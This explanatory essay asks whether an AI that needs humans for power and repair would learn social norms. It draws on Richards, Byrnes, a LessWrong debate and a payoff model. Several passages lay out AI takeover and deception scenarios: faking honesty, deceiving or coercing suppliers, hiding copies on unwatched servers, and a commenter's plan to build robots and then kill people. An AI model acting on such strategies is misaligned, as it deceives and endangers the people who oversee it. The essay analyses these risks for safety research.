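# Whether an AI that depends on humans would learn to follow social norms

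## The argument from dependence and the terms it uses

In discussions of advanced AI safety, the argument from dependence is that an AI's need for people would give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Every AI system in use today runs on electricity from power stations that people operate and on chips that people install and replace. Some researchers think an AI that learns from experience would discover this reason for itself. Critics reply that a capable enough AI could build robots to do the same work and then do without people.

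Would an AI that learns from experience and needs people to keep it running learn to follow human social norms? Would it keep following them once it no longer needed people?

A *social norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group enforce and expect one another to follow. Setman and Kelly, in a 2020 entry in an online encyclopedia of philosophy, count as norms the rules against theft and promise-breaking and the rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation. A widespread habit is not necessarily a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out, they do so whether or not they expect others to.

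The AI here is an *experience-learning agent*, meaning one that gets most of its competence from the results of its own actions rather than from human text or demonstrations. People learn to ride a bicycle this way, by wobbling and falling off. Today's chatbots are different because they absorb an enormous amount of human writing, including its norms, before they act. An agent without that training would have to learn about norms from the results of its own actions.

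### The argument in six steps

1. The agent learns what pays. It has a *reward function*, the rule that scores what happens to it and so drives what it learns. In people, the pleasure of eating when hungry plays this part. From the scores the agent builds up a *value function*, its learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. A diner who walks past an empty restaurant because empty restaurants have disappointed before is going by an estimate of this sort.

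2. The agent needs power, parts and repair. This holds for almost any reward function, since an agent that has stopped running can do nothing further to earn reward.

3. People supply these things. The agent is therefore in a state of *dependence*: it cannot keep running, or reach its goals, without what others supply. A diver who breathes through a hose from a boat depends on the crew in the same way.

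4. People withdraw supply from norm-breakers. Withdrawal is a *sanction*, a cost that others impose on someone who breaks a norm. Neighbours impose one when they stop lending tools to the man who returns them broken.

5. So the agent learns to comply. Plans that break norms end in lost supply, the agent's estimate of their value falls, and it drops them. *Social pressure* is the influence that expected sanctions and approval have on its choices. A guest who lowers his voice before anyone has frowned is responding to it.

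6. So, on a stronger version of the argument, the agent comes to hold the norms as its own.

The last two steps describe different kinds of norm-following. *Instrumental compliance* is following a norm only because, and only while, doing so benefits the agent, like a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it. An *internalised norm* is one that an agent follows for its own sake, even when breaking it would benefit the agent, like a driver who waits at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning. Steps 1 to 4 give some support to instrumental compliance but much less to internalisation, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from confusing the two.

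Almost nobody disputes step 2. Connor Leahy, who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity, also says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that energy is useful to a system whatever its goal. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that a very intelligent system would by default disempower any other intelligent beings in its way. An AI's need for energy therefore doesn't by itself show how it would behave. The argument from dependence relies on the further claim that people control the supply and will use that control.

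The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards is among those who defend the claim about supply. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, he, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare people's role in the life of an AI to that of oxygen-producing plants in human life. They expect a superintelligent system to recognise this and preserve humanity. Their argument is shorter than the six-step one, but its conclusion is weaker. An AI could preserve its suppliers without obeying their norms, just as a beekeeper takes good care of bees without following the rules of the hive. Compliance would follow only if people also made supply conditional on good conduct.

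This demands a lot of the people who have to do the punishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sanctions generally work well in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, know who everyone is and can easily see what others do. Even there, whoever punishes usually has to give something up, and each member may prefer to leave it to somebody else. A company that shuts off a profitable AI loses the profit. Late or disproportionate punishment is also hard to understand, and so is often ineffective. If people cut the power a month after the offence, a learning agent might not connect the two.

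People may be able to deal with a rogue system by pulling its plug, as *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023), a post on the economics blog Economics from the Top Down, argues. But an agent learns nothing from this most drastic sanction if it is switched off for good. Step 5 therefore needs either smaller sanctions that the agent survives or an agent that can foresee permanent shutdown without having undergone it.

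### The counterargument

The main counterargument is that step 3 will not stay true, even though people supply today's AI systems. Its central idea is *self-sufficiency*, the ability of AI systems and their machines to power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour. A farm that saves its own seed and breeds its own draught animals is nearly self-sufficient, but it still buys tools such as ploughs.

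Richards and colleagues say that a superintelligent AI might decide people were superfluous if machines did all the mining, shipping, power-plant maintenance, chip-making, data-centre construction and cable-laying, and the logistics connecting them. They think this is a long way off and that each major advance towards it would give people a chance to intervene. On their view dependence could end, so safety depends on timing and on what people do in the meantime. Economics from the Top Down goes much further and puts the existential risk from an AI without a body that sustains and copies itself at "precisely zero", because only eons of evolution have ever produced such a body. It infers that dependence is close to permanent from the fact that nobody has yet engineered a way out of it, which is weak evidence about machines that people are actively trying to improve.

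Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees, and robots are not the only way for an AI to become less dependent on particular people. An agent's *outside option* is what it could still obtain if the others stopped cooperating with it. An employee with a second job offer has a good outside option. If one company cut off an AI, another company or a government might be willing to run it. Such an AI would still depend on humans, but it would have little to fear from the particular people whose norms it had broken.

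### A model of repeated choice

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these pieces fit together. It is a cost-benefit model, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for models in which agents follow norms to avoid penalties or win approval.

Suppose that time comes in equal periods and that an agent which complies receives supply worth *c* in each. The agent gives a payoff in the next period a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to the same payoff now, so a patient agent has a *d* close to 1. The lifetime value of complying is then

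V = c + dc + d²c + … = c/(1−d).

Now let the agent consider breaking a norm once. It gains *g* on top of this period's supply. With probability *p* people catch it and cut it off for good, and from the next period it has only its outside option, with a lifetime value of *F*. With probability 1−*p* nobody notices, and it goes back to complying. The two courses are worth:

- complying: c + dV
- breaking the norm: c + g + d[(1−p)V + pF]

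Subtracting one from the other, complying is at least as good when

g ≤ d·p·(V−F).

The right-hand side is the largest temptation that the threat of losing supply can outweigh. With c = 1 and d = 0.95, V is 20. If people catch half of all breaches (p = 0.5), the threshold is 9.5 for an agent with no outside option (F = 0). It falls to 0.95 for an agent that could replace nine-tenths of what cooperation brings it (F = 18). At F = 20 the threshold is 0, and any gain from breaking the norm is worth taking.

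The same sums for other rates of detection:

| Chance of being caught | F = 0 | F = 18 | F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0 |
| p = 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| p = 1 | 19 | 1.9 | 0 |

Surveillance acts through *p* and robots act through *F*. Better surveillance helps a great deal while the agent has no alternative to human supply. It helps less and less as the alternative improves. Perfect detection of an agent with F = 18 deters no more than one-in-ten detection of an agent with F = 0, and once F reaches 20 the watchers can see everything and it makes no difference, because catching the agent costs it nothing. (Strictly, *p* is the chance that someone notices the breach and also acts on it. A breach that everyone sees and nobody punishes counts as undetected.)

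Compliance can also fail well before the agent is fully self-sufficient. With p = 0.5 and F = 0, the agent would not commit a breach worth 3 to it. If F rises to 14, the threshold is 2.85 and the agent commits the breach, although it could replace only 70 per cent of what people give it. As the agent's outside option slowly improves, the most tempting breaches become worthwhile first, so it might stop respecting property some time before it stops being polite.

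The model keeps *F* fixed, which if anything makes the argument from dependence look stronger than it is. An agent that expected its outside option to improve could behave very well in the early periods to stay supplied until it could manage alone.

### Keeping the supply without keeping the norms

The model also assumes that an agent can only comply with a norm or break it and hope nobody notices. A dependent agent has other options, because it needs what humans supply, and good conduct is only one way to get it.

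An AI that depends on humans can please its suppliers. Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), suspects that a learning agent would more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across. Reactions that are supposed to teach the agent to follow the norm would then teach it to appear to follow the norm. The AI can also deceive its suppliers outright, which lowers *p* in the model.

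The agent can also coerce its suppliers. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who works on robotics, distinguishes voluntary cooperation, which rests on trust, from coerced cooperation, which rests on a credible threat of punishment. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) describes threats that keep partners from exploiting one another, but an agent can also threaten its suppliers. If they are afraid to cut it off, being caught leaves the agent with V instead of F, and the right-hand side of the inequality drops to zero. The agent still depends on its suppliers as much as before, just as hostage-takers depend on the people who send in food.

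Richards and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They grant that someone could imagine a superintelligent AI manipulating people into building its power plants or deploying weapons for it, and they propose teaching people to resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise phishing. Such training may well help against today's scams. It would work against a system that is better than people at almost every cognitive task only if they noticed the manipulation, and it is uncertain whether they would.

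### Complying without internalising

The other gap lies between steps 5 and 6. The model can include an internalised norm by adding one term. Let *m* be the agent's loss from breaking a norm in itself, whether or not anyone finds out. Complying is then better when g ≤ d·p·(V−F) + m. At F = 20 the first term is zero, so complying is better when g ≤ m. Whether norms would outlast dependence therefore depends on whether *m* is greater than zero, and by how much.

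The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often follow a norm even in complete anonymity, where fear of sanctions can't be the motive, and it gives more than one explanation. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that long contact with parents and others makes a society's values part of the personality, so that a person feels guilt or shame at the prospect of breaking a norm. Experiments count against the broad form of this theory, since what people think is right often fails to predict what they do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a more modest account, in which a norm learned in a close-knit group becomes a default rule. People carry it into new situations and drop it only when the disadvantages of following it clearly and substantially outweigh the benefits.

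Bicchieri's account is more encouraging for the argument from dependence because it doesn't require the learner to feel guilt, only to save effort by following norms by default. But such a default only delays the point at which the agent stops following them. If its outside option kept improving, the agent would eventually notice what it was losing by following the norms, and it would notice sooner than a busy human if it could recalculate with little effort.

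Byrnes instead attributes human norm-following to *innate social drives*, which are built-in parts of a creature's reward function that make approval, company or another's welfare rewarding in itself. A toddler who beams at applause has such a drive. In a forum discussion, Byrnes argues that almost all humans are intrinsically motivated to follow cultural norms, because most people care very strongly about doing what would look good to those they respect. They experience this simply as a sense of what one does. If this is right, step 6 relies on an unstated premise, that the learner already has social drives. Experience turns social pressure into internalised norms in creatures that have these drives, and an AI has them only if somebody builds them into its reward function. Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* (2022) illustrates the point with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns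 to win at chess under one reward function and would learn to lose, with equal skill, under another.

Byrnes is unsure how well such drives would hold up even if they were built into an AI. He asks whether human honesty rests on a faint fear of getting caught, which would fade in an agent powerful enough to be certain it wouldn't be caught. An agent with only that fear would wait until it had a really good plan. But Byrnes notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, and that he'll happily annoy people by disagreeing with them when he's confident he is right. He concludes that he is honest mostly because he takes pride in it. He thinks motives like this could survive a great imbalance of power, but that they do not arise automatically.

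While that agent waits, its record may look the same as that of an agent with internalised norms. As long as every temptation stays below d·p·(V−F), both agents always comply, so an observer cannot tell them apart, however long they behave well. The observer can distinguish them only when the threat is missing, either because nobody is watching or because the agent no longer needs what the watchers supply.

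## Blake Richards's argument and the reply that AI could build robots

Blake Richards has given two different reasons for not worrying about a rogue AI. In 2022 he argued that AI systems would be too specialised to escape human control. A year later he and three co-authors argued that even a system better than people at almost everything would need people too much to get rid of them. Only the later argument is about dependence, and in it they did not go as far as claiming that an AI would learn social norms.

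### Too specialised to take over

Richards made the 2022 argument in an interview on The Inside View, a podcast hosted by Michaël Trazzi, who published excerpts in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk* (2022). Richards starts from the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no learning algorithm can beat all the others on every possible task. He knows that these tasks include many bizarre ones nobody cares about, so he doesn't rely on the theorem alone. He expects that, in practice, useful systems will be good at a wide range of things but never at everything.

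In Richards's view, a system that writes excellent code could write a successor that codes even better, but the successor would not improve at anything else as a result. The system also would not be much good at manipulating people or escaping their control, which Richards regards as a separate skill. A commenter objected that language models had already shown promise at both coding and persuasion, and developments since then have supported the objection.

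According to another reply in the same discussion, Richards's point about manipulation doesn't help much even if it's true. Without robots or persuasion, a coding AI could break into servers that nobody watches closely and run copies of itself there to learn and plan. The copies would still need electricity that people generate, but the people whose norms the AI had broken couldn't cut it off because they wouldn't know where it was.

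Richards also said that current AI systems cannot connect an action with an outcome that comes a month later, a difficulty that researchers call long-term credit assignment. This remark about his own field matters more for norms than his arguments about risk do, because it supports the worry that a learning agent would gain little from late punishment, and human institutions usually punish slowly.

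### Byrnes's response

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes disputes Richards's claim about specialisation. He suspects that Richards is picturing a more advanced version of today's narrow programs. He argues that if an AI as general as a competent human were asked to predict the shapes of proteins and didn't know how, it would download AlphaFold, an existing program for the job. If AlphaFold didn't exist, the AI would read the textbooks and start inventing it.

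Byrnes then imagines the mathematician John von Neumann as a young man, with the scientific literature, a cluster of computers, a robotics lab, money to hire technicians, and 30 years. Byrnes says he might be able to build a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials. Working out what machine each job needs and getting it built takes much the same skill, even though directing traffic and making chemicals have little in common. An AI with that skill could also copy itself into a team and might think a hundred times faster than von Neumann did.

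Byrnes was writing about generality rather than survival, but his thought experiment includes most of what an AI would need to end its dependence, including hired technicians. He also imagines an AI that wants to invent a better solar cell, realises it needs more computing power, finds that renting it costs money, and considers stealing the money. Byrnes thinks that whether it would go ahead depends on its loss functions (the scores that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce, which play the same role here as a reward function). He later defended this position against the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He thinks nobody yet knows which loss functions would produce an AI that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity, let alone one that respects property. When a commenter suggested that no loss function would stay safe under enough optimisation, Byrnes agreed that this might be so.

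Byrnes's response and Trazzi's excerpts from the interview don't discuss dependence, social pressure, or robots that would keep an AI running. The dispute over robots began with Richards's 2023 essay in the magazine Noema.

### The ecological argument

Richards and colleagues say that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat until the other could not live there. They argue that current AI does not threaten people in any of these ways.

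They say AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply the energy, raw materials, chips and networks it uses. Nor, they say, can it physically hunt anyone. A superintelligent system in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill a great many people, but governments would first have to build such weapons and put the system in charge of them, and the public could object before that happened. They estimate that AI's carbon emissions are tiny compared with those of construction and transport, which together produce over a third of the total, and they point out that people have to build the data centres.

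The answer about resources is weaker than it looks, because people can supply an AI and still compete with it. A town and a data centre can both need power from the same station or, in a dry summer, water from the same river. The town is protected because people decide who gets the power. The answers about weapons and emissions also depend on human control, so all three would weaken at once if people lost control of supply.

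Richards and his coauthors also dispute the link between intelligence and extinction. They cite the Late Devonian period, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species needn't be intelligent to destroy others, but it is an odd one to offer as reassurance. The plants changed the air simply by growing, and an AI that no longer needed people could do similar damage without deciding anything about them.

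Richards put the positive half of the argument more forcefully in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023). He says natural selection mostly rewards a species for finding a niche that complements those of its neighbours. Direct struggles for dominance happen when two species occupy the same niche, as when an invasive species arrives. He argues that people and AI occupy complementary niches, since people generate the electricity, mine the metals and make the chips that AI needs. So any AI "worth its salt" that aimed at survival and reproduction would seek above all to preserve humanity, and would look for ways to work with people. He adds that the prospect of superintelligence makes him more confident, because a cleverer system would understand this better.

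His co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas also treats cooperation as central. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he traces the human "intelligence explosion" to the time when people formed societies and began living and working together. But those people could not manage alone, so their history is good evidence that creatures who need one another can become very cooperative and little evidence of how a creature that has stopped needing anyone would behave.

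In the podcast, Richards uses "norm" to mean something broader than a social norm. He defines intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, where a norm is any standard of what is desired and what isn't. Survival is a norm in this sense, and so is sorting pictures of dogs from pictures of cars. He includes social norms as part of what people want from an AI, since it should be able to do what a person or an organisation asks. He predicts that if AI depended on people, people would survive and AI would find it worthwhile to cooperate with them. This is a weaker claim than that AI would obey their norms, and he doesn't claim that an AI would learn social norms because it depended on people.

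The prediction also has a large exception, which is any AI that does not look ahead. Richards says he fears dumb systems far more than superintelligent ones, and mentions the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which explodes its nuclear bombs automatically if the Soviet Union is attacked. In the model of repeated choice above, a patient agent (d = 0.95) with no outside option and even odds of being caught would resist any temptation worth up to 9.5. If an agent instead gives the next period only half the weight of the present one (d = 0.5), the value of lifelong supply drops from 20 to 2, and the threshold falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. This agent needs people just as much as the patient one does, but the need hardly restrains it. An AI could be brilliant at many tasks and still be this short-sighted if its makers rewarded it for quick results.

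### Present suppliers and necessary ones

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the dependence argument bluntly. Its author calls the relationship between AI and people symbiotic and says that an AI that exterminated humanity would be committing suicide, because the electricity would stop. The author adds that people can live without AI but not the reverse, so a rational AI would notice this imbalance and cooperate.

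The most general reply to Richards's post is that people currently support AI, but his argument doesn't show that they are necessary to it. If a house stands on wooden props, someone can put in steel ones and then remove the wood without harming the house. Defenders of the argument have to show that nothing could replace people, or at least that nothing will for as long as the argument has to hold.

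Another commenter sketches how the replacement might go:

1. The AI persuades people to build a general-purpose robot body that can do complex manual work. The commenter mentions SayCan, a Google project on robots of this sort.
2. Copies of the AI operate these robots and take over its maintenance and power generation. They can also build and run a factory that makes more robots.
3. Once it can manage without people, the AI kills them.

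The first step needs human help, but the AI may hardly have to persuade anyone, because companies already build general-purpose robots that they expect to sell. Owners might also gladly pay for the maintenance work in the second step. An AI could follow this plan for years without breaking a norm, since it would be improving its outside option by doing what its owners had asked. This is a problem for the argument from dependence, because social pressure works on conduct that others disapprove of, and people would have nothing to punish.

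The AI also wouldn't need hostile intentions at the start. It might help build robots for ordinary commercial reasons and only later be able to do without people.

A third commenter brings up Uber, which needed human drivers to make any money but still tried to develop driverless cars. If anything, its dependence on drivers was the reason for the project, since they were expensive. Drivers kept working for Uber despite the project. Together they could have cut off the company's income, but each of them had rent to pay and the threat was some years away. People who supply an AI today are in a somewhat similar position. The commenter doesn't mention that Uber sold its driverless-car division in 2020, having failed to replace its drivers. A strong motive to end a dependence therefore doesn't guarantee the means to do so, and the sceptics about robots are making a claim about the means.

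Another objection under the post is that even if an AI continued to need people, it could keep them as slaves or livestock. People depend on chickens and look after billions of them, which keeps chickens numerous but doesn't obviously benefit each chicken. Richards's comparison with oxygen-producing plants has the same weakness, because people who value a forest for its oxygen may still cut it down and plant a faster-growing one.

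### Whether slow robotics is an answer

Richards and colleagues anticipate the reply that AI could build robots. They argue that robotics is developing much more slowly than AI and probably will continue to. AI has advanced quickly because the work happens in a digital world, where computing power grows exponentially, copying is almost instant and machines can automate the optimisation. A robot arm has none of these advantages. Someone has to machine and ship its parts, and its bearings wear out.

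*The AI apocalypse myth* agrees and adds that every impressive demonstration of automation so far comes from a tightly controlled setting, including "lights-out" factories, which run without workers. Welding the same joint all day on a level floor is much easier for a robot than finding a fault in a substation after a storm.

The commenter who raised Uber had two answers. First, robotics might speed up if much cleverer researchers worked on it. Engineers already understand how jointed machines move far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network, so the remaining problems might be numerous but not mysterious, and they might be solved quickly if a tenth of the world's thinking power went into them. This is plausible, but it may exaggerate what thinking can do by itself, since somebody would still have to dig a mine however well it was designed.

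The second answer doesn't rely on any speed-up. It applies even if an automated supply chain takes 30 years, because the post concedes that AIs would eventually no longer need people.

The model of repeated choice makes it easy to see what the delay is worth. Suppose that an agent's outside option F rises steadily from 0 to 20 over T years, at which point it can replace everything people give it, and that the agent judges each temptation by the outside option it has at the time. With d = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the largest temptation that the threat outweighs after t years is

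9.5 × (1 − t/T).

A breach worth 3 to the agent becomes worthwhile when this falls below 3, just over 68 per cent of the way through. The numbers are again invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

| Years until the agent could replace everything (T) | Year in which a breach worth 3 starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 20.5 |
| 60 | 41.1 |

If robotics takes twice as long, the only effect is that the period of good behaviour lasts twice as long. Slow progress in robotics therefore counts against the prediction that an AI will turn on people next year, but not against the claim that its dependence on them will end. Only a physical obstacle that kept robots from ever doing the work would count against that claim, and neither the essay nor the post identifies one.

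A better defence of Richards's position is that people could use the time before full automation. He and his co-authors expect many checkpoints along the way at which people can step in. The visibility of heavy industry supports this view, since people living near a copper mine or a chip factory would notice it being automated.

Even if people notice a step towards AI that can do without them, somebody still has to understand why it matters, have the authority to stop it, and be willing to accept the losses from doing so. Suppose that a mining company buys trucks that drive themselves, a port replaces its crane operators, and an electricity company in another country lets software manage its repairs. Each company has an ordinary commercial reason and breaks no rule. None of these changes suddenly makes people unnecessary, so there is no obvious moment to object. One of the LessWrong commenters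 says designers also have an incentive to remove the person in the loop, because that person is expensive.

Richards's own proposals are somewhat at odds with the checkpoints. On the Super Data Science Podcast, he says he would start with voluntary audits, in which companies pay independent agencies to test their models, much as firms pay for credit ratings. Legal liability for obvious negligence would back these up. He worries that compulsory testing would hurt a young industry, though he wants heavier regulation where lives are at stake, especially in the military. Such audits could reveal that a model leaks private data, but they would be poorly suited to detecting that the world's ports and mines no longer need people, because that is not a property of any one model.

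Richards is also confident because he doesn't think people will want a fully automated economy, which he thinks would look a lot like a dystopia. He expects AI to develop mostly as a set of tools that supplement human abilities. He may be right about what people want, but each company would decide only about its own mine or port, and could reasonably think that automating it would make no difference to the fate of humanity.

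The essay also puts the point of danger too late. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if machines ran every link in the supply chain. But in the table above, the serious breach becomes worthwhile for the AI well before that, so it would be too late to start worrying only once every industry was automated.

The LessWrong post suggests a different safeguard, in which millions of other AIs that also want to go on existing would act as a kind of police against a rogue one. The commenter who raised Uber answers that this works only while killing people would destroy the AIs too. Once the AIs could all survive without people, most of them would lose their reason to stop a rogue at the same time as the rogue lost its reason for restraint.

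### How legumes deal with cheats

Richards is right that cooperation between species is common. But biologists who study it have found that dependence on a partner often doesn't prevent cheating unless something also leaves the cheater worse off.

Legumes such as soybeans and clover are a well-studied case. Bacteria called rhizobia live in small swellings on the plant's roots, called nodules, and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them sugars in return. Because many strains share one plant, a strain could take the sugar and save energy by not converting nitrogen, while the other strains keep the plant alive.

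Two mechanisms can limit this. The first is *partner choice*, which means picking good partners before dealing with them. Legumes do this to some extent by responding to chemical signals from the bacteria and admitting only some strains, but the signals do not reliably show how much nitrogen a strain will deliver. The second is sanctions, which the plant applies after it has let the bacteria in.

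In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans sanction root bacteria that fail to provide nitrogen. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen, so that normally cooperative bacteria could not provide it. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that provided no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that did. The plants seemed to be reducing the oxygen supply to the nodules that provided no nitrogen.

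This rather helps the argument from dependence, because the bacteria don't need a conscience as long as the plant can measure what each nodule delivers and cut off one without losing the rest. People could imitate this by running many AI systems and withdrawing power from those that misbehave. They would have to avoid relying too much on any one system, since a plant with a single nodule could hardly starve it without harming itself. They would also have to measure what a system actually does, because an AI, unlike a bacterium, can study its judges.

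The same partnership can weaken when one partner gets what it needs elsewhere. A legume in soil already rich in nitrogen grows fewer nodules, as it gains less from feeding bacteria in return for nitrogen. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues reported on fields that researchers had fertilised with nitrogen for 22 years. They grew clover with rhizobia from the fertilised plots and from unfertilised plots nearby. The plants with bacteria from the fertilised plots grew 17 to 30 per cent less. The partnership had not ended, but the bacteria had evolved to be less helpful to the plants, apparently because fertiliser had weakened the arrangement that kept them useful.

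Fertiliser gives clover another way to get what it used to depend on the exchange for, as robots would for an AI. Richards's analogy therefore supports him as long as the exchange stays valuable to both sides and each can respond to cheating. It also suggests that cooperation may weaken gradually once those conditions no longer hold. Examples from nature are also biased towards reassurance, because the mutualisms that biologists can study today are the ones that lasted.

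### What happened to horses

One commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* gives the example of horses, which people depended on for ploughing, haulage and transport until motor vehicles became better and cheaper. The number of horses then fell sharply. In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, according to agricultural census figures.

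In 1900 the economy would have collapsed without horses, but farmers later replaced them with tractors. This didn't require any hatred of horses, since each farmer just bought a tractor, sold a team and did not breed another. The change took about 40 years, which is slow by the standards of software.

People differ from horses facing the tractor in one way: they can, in principle, see a replacement coming, have a say in whether it is built, and refuse to work until its production stops. Richards's checkpoints amount to these abilities. How reassuring this is depends on whether people would act together and in time.

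The American horse population later recovered to several million, and people keep most of them for riding, sport and company. Horses now survive mainly because people like them. Once robots had taken over people's work, people would also have to rely on being liked rather than on being useful.

The LessWrong post argues that an AI would like people too, because intelligent beings come to reflect on the lives of others, and humans go to greater lengths than any other animal to protect habitats. It compares an AI that no longer needs people to grown children, who do not usually murder their parents.

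A commenter counters with the example of a violent parent who has said that a dead child is better than a lawyer child. The parent finds the child's hidden law books in the middle of a snowstorm, when the child has nowhere to run. Even a jury might forgive the child for striking first. The parent stands for people who threaten to shut down an AI whose goals they dislike. The threat of such a sanction gives a dependent AI a reason to comply, but also a reason to get rid of whoever is making the threat as soon as it can safely do so.

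The commenter also doubts that compassion comes with intelligence. Humans are the only example of a species whose concern for others grew with its intelligence, and they were already social animals. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary, and nobody knows whether a much cleverer octopus would care about others.

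## How dependent children acquire norms, and why some people know norms without caring

Human children seem to be the best evidence for the argument from dependence. They can't feed or shelter themselves, adults praise and punish them for years, and most grow into people who keep many norms even when nobody is watching. If their dependence caused this, a dependent AI might also come to keep norms. But children also have brains that evolved in social groups, and a small minority grow up knowing the rules without caring about them.

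### The interdependence hypothesis

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares young children with chimpanzees and other great apes. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) argue in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* that dependence made humans cooperative, mainly by changing what they inherit. They call this the interdependence hypothesis.

In the first step of the authors' account, early humans came to need partners to eat. The authors model this as a stag hunt. A hunter can catch a hare alone. Two hunters together can catch a stag, which is worth much more to each of them, but both have to let their hares go first. Once people depended on each other for food, each had a direct interest in keeping good partners alive. They also avoided anyone who hogged the meat or let others do the dangerous work. People with a bad reputation went hungry, so good collaborators left more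 descendants.

The paper gives a condition for when it pays to help someone in trouble:

sB > C

Here C is what the helper gives up, B is the benefit to the other person, and s is how much the helper needs that person as a future partner. With B = 10 and C = 3, helping is worthwhile if s is above 0.3. As an agent's alternatives to its partners improve, s falls, and at s = 0 no help is worth giving. So if people had only calculated in this way, they would have stopped being kind when they stopped needing each other.

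The second step explains why it didn't. Groups grew and began to compete. Each member mattered less, and slackers were harder to identify. Hunters' judgements about particular partners turned into rules for everybody in the group, and people began applying the rules to themselves as guilt and shame. Someone who takes honey that others need may enjoy having it and still feel guilty. On this account, guilt is useful to the thief because it prevents another theft and, if others see it, persuades them that they needn't punish the thief further.

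There is some evidence that cooperation can outlast a particular form of dependence. Tomasello and his co-authors note that today's hunter-gatherers often hunt with little collaboration, very likely because projectile weapons let one person kill from a safe distance. These weapons give hunters a better outside option, yet they still carry the meat home and share it. They also still depend on their group in other ways, so the case is not a clean test.

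The authors admit that their account is speculative. In a comment published with the article, the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes objects that babies are eager for joint activity long before they are old enough to forage. She prefers Sarah Hrdy's explanation, in which human mothers relied on helpers and had another baby before the last could feed itself. These babies couldn't count on their mother's full attention, so those who could win people over were more likely to survive. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, later took up this account.

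Hawkes's version is closer to the situation of an AI, because the dependent party is helpless and tries to keep its carers interested. But in both versions dependence works through births and deaths over a very long time. Tomasello and colleagues tentatively place the start of active collaborative hunting about 800,000 years ago. A child born today inherits motives that dependence shaped in its ancestors, so it doesn't have to work out from scratch that partners matter.

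Apes raised by people offer a rough check on whether dependence and upbringing would be enough without those motives. According to Tomasello and colleagues, when an adult suddenly stopped playing a shared game, 18-month-old children tried to get the adult to start again. Chimpanzees raised by humans did not, although they had also depended on people for food and care. The comparison isn't decisive, since chimpanzees differ from children in understanding as well as motivation, and a capable AI might understand joint projects very well.

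### Why natural selection would favour internalised norms

Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, start from copying rather than hunting. They use "norm psychology" for the mental equipment with which people detect norms, remember them, follow them and react to those who break them. Their account of how humans acquired it goes roughly like this:

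1. Useful knowledge, such as how to make tools and prepare food, accumulated until no individual could have invented it all. People who were good at learning from others did better.
2. Learners copied successful people and common practices, so members of a group became alike. It then paid to do things the way everyone else did.
3. Groups began to enforce their practices through reputation and punishment, which made it costly to deviate.
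4. Groups with more cooperative norms tended to beat or outgrow other groups, or to attract their members.
5. In a world full of enforced norms, people who quickly spotted the local rules and felt moved to follow them avoided trouble and had more surviving children.

Enforcement can stabilise almost any costly behaviour, whether or not anybody benefits. Chudek and Henrich give the example of societies that deform infants' skulls. Social pressure therefore pushes a learner towards whatever the people around it enforce, which may not be decent conduct. On this account, those rules became mostly cooperative only because groups competed with each other.

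Chudek and Henrich explain internalisation as a way of protecting people from their own bad judgement. Someone who weighs every temptation separately will sometimes take a small gain now and lose much more later, or underestimate the chance of getting caught. A person who simply feels that stealing is wrong avoids those mistakes. In brain-imaging studies that they review, cooperating in the locally expected way activated the same reward circuits as receiving money, and breaking a promise took mental effort. They conclude that people who have acquired a norm have to think to break it.

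Humans may have evolved to internalise norms partly because they are impatient and misjudge their chances of being caught breaking them. If so, an AI without these weaknesses would have less use for internalised norms, since it would lose little by deciding case by case whether to comply. It may therefore be less likely to develop a conscience.

### Three-year-olds and the puppet

Children begin enforcing rules early. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a made-up game called daxing, in which players used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also showed them that tilting the board would get the block into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board.

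The children lost nothing from Max's mistake, but the three-year-olds often objected, with remarks such as "It does not go like this!" They objected much less when the adult had presented both methods as equally good. The two-year-olds also protested more when Max made a mistake, but they mostly gave him orders ("Take the stick!") and seldom talked about how the game ought to go. Each age group had 24 children.

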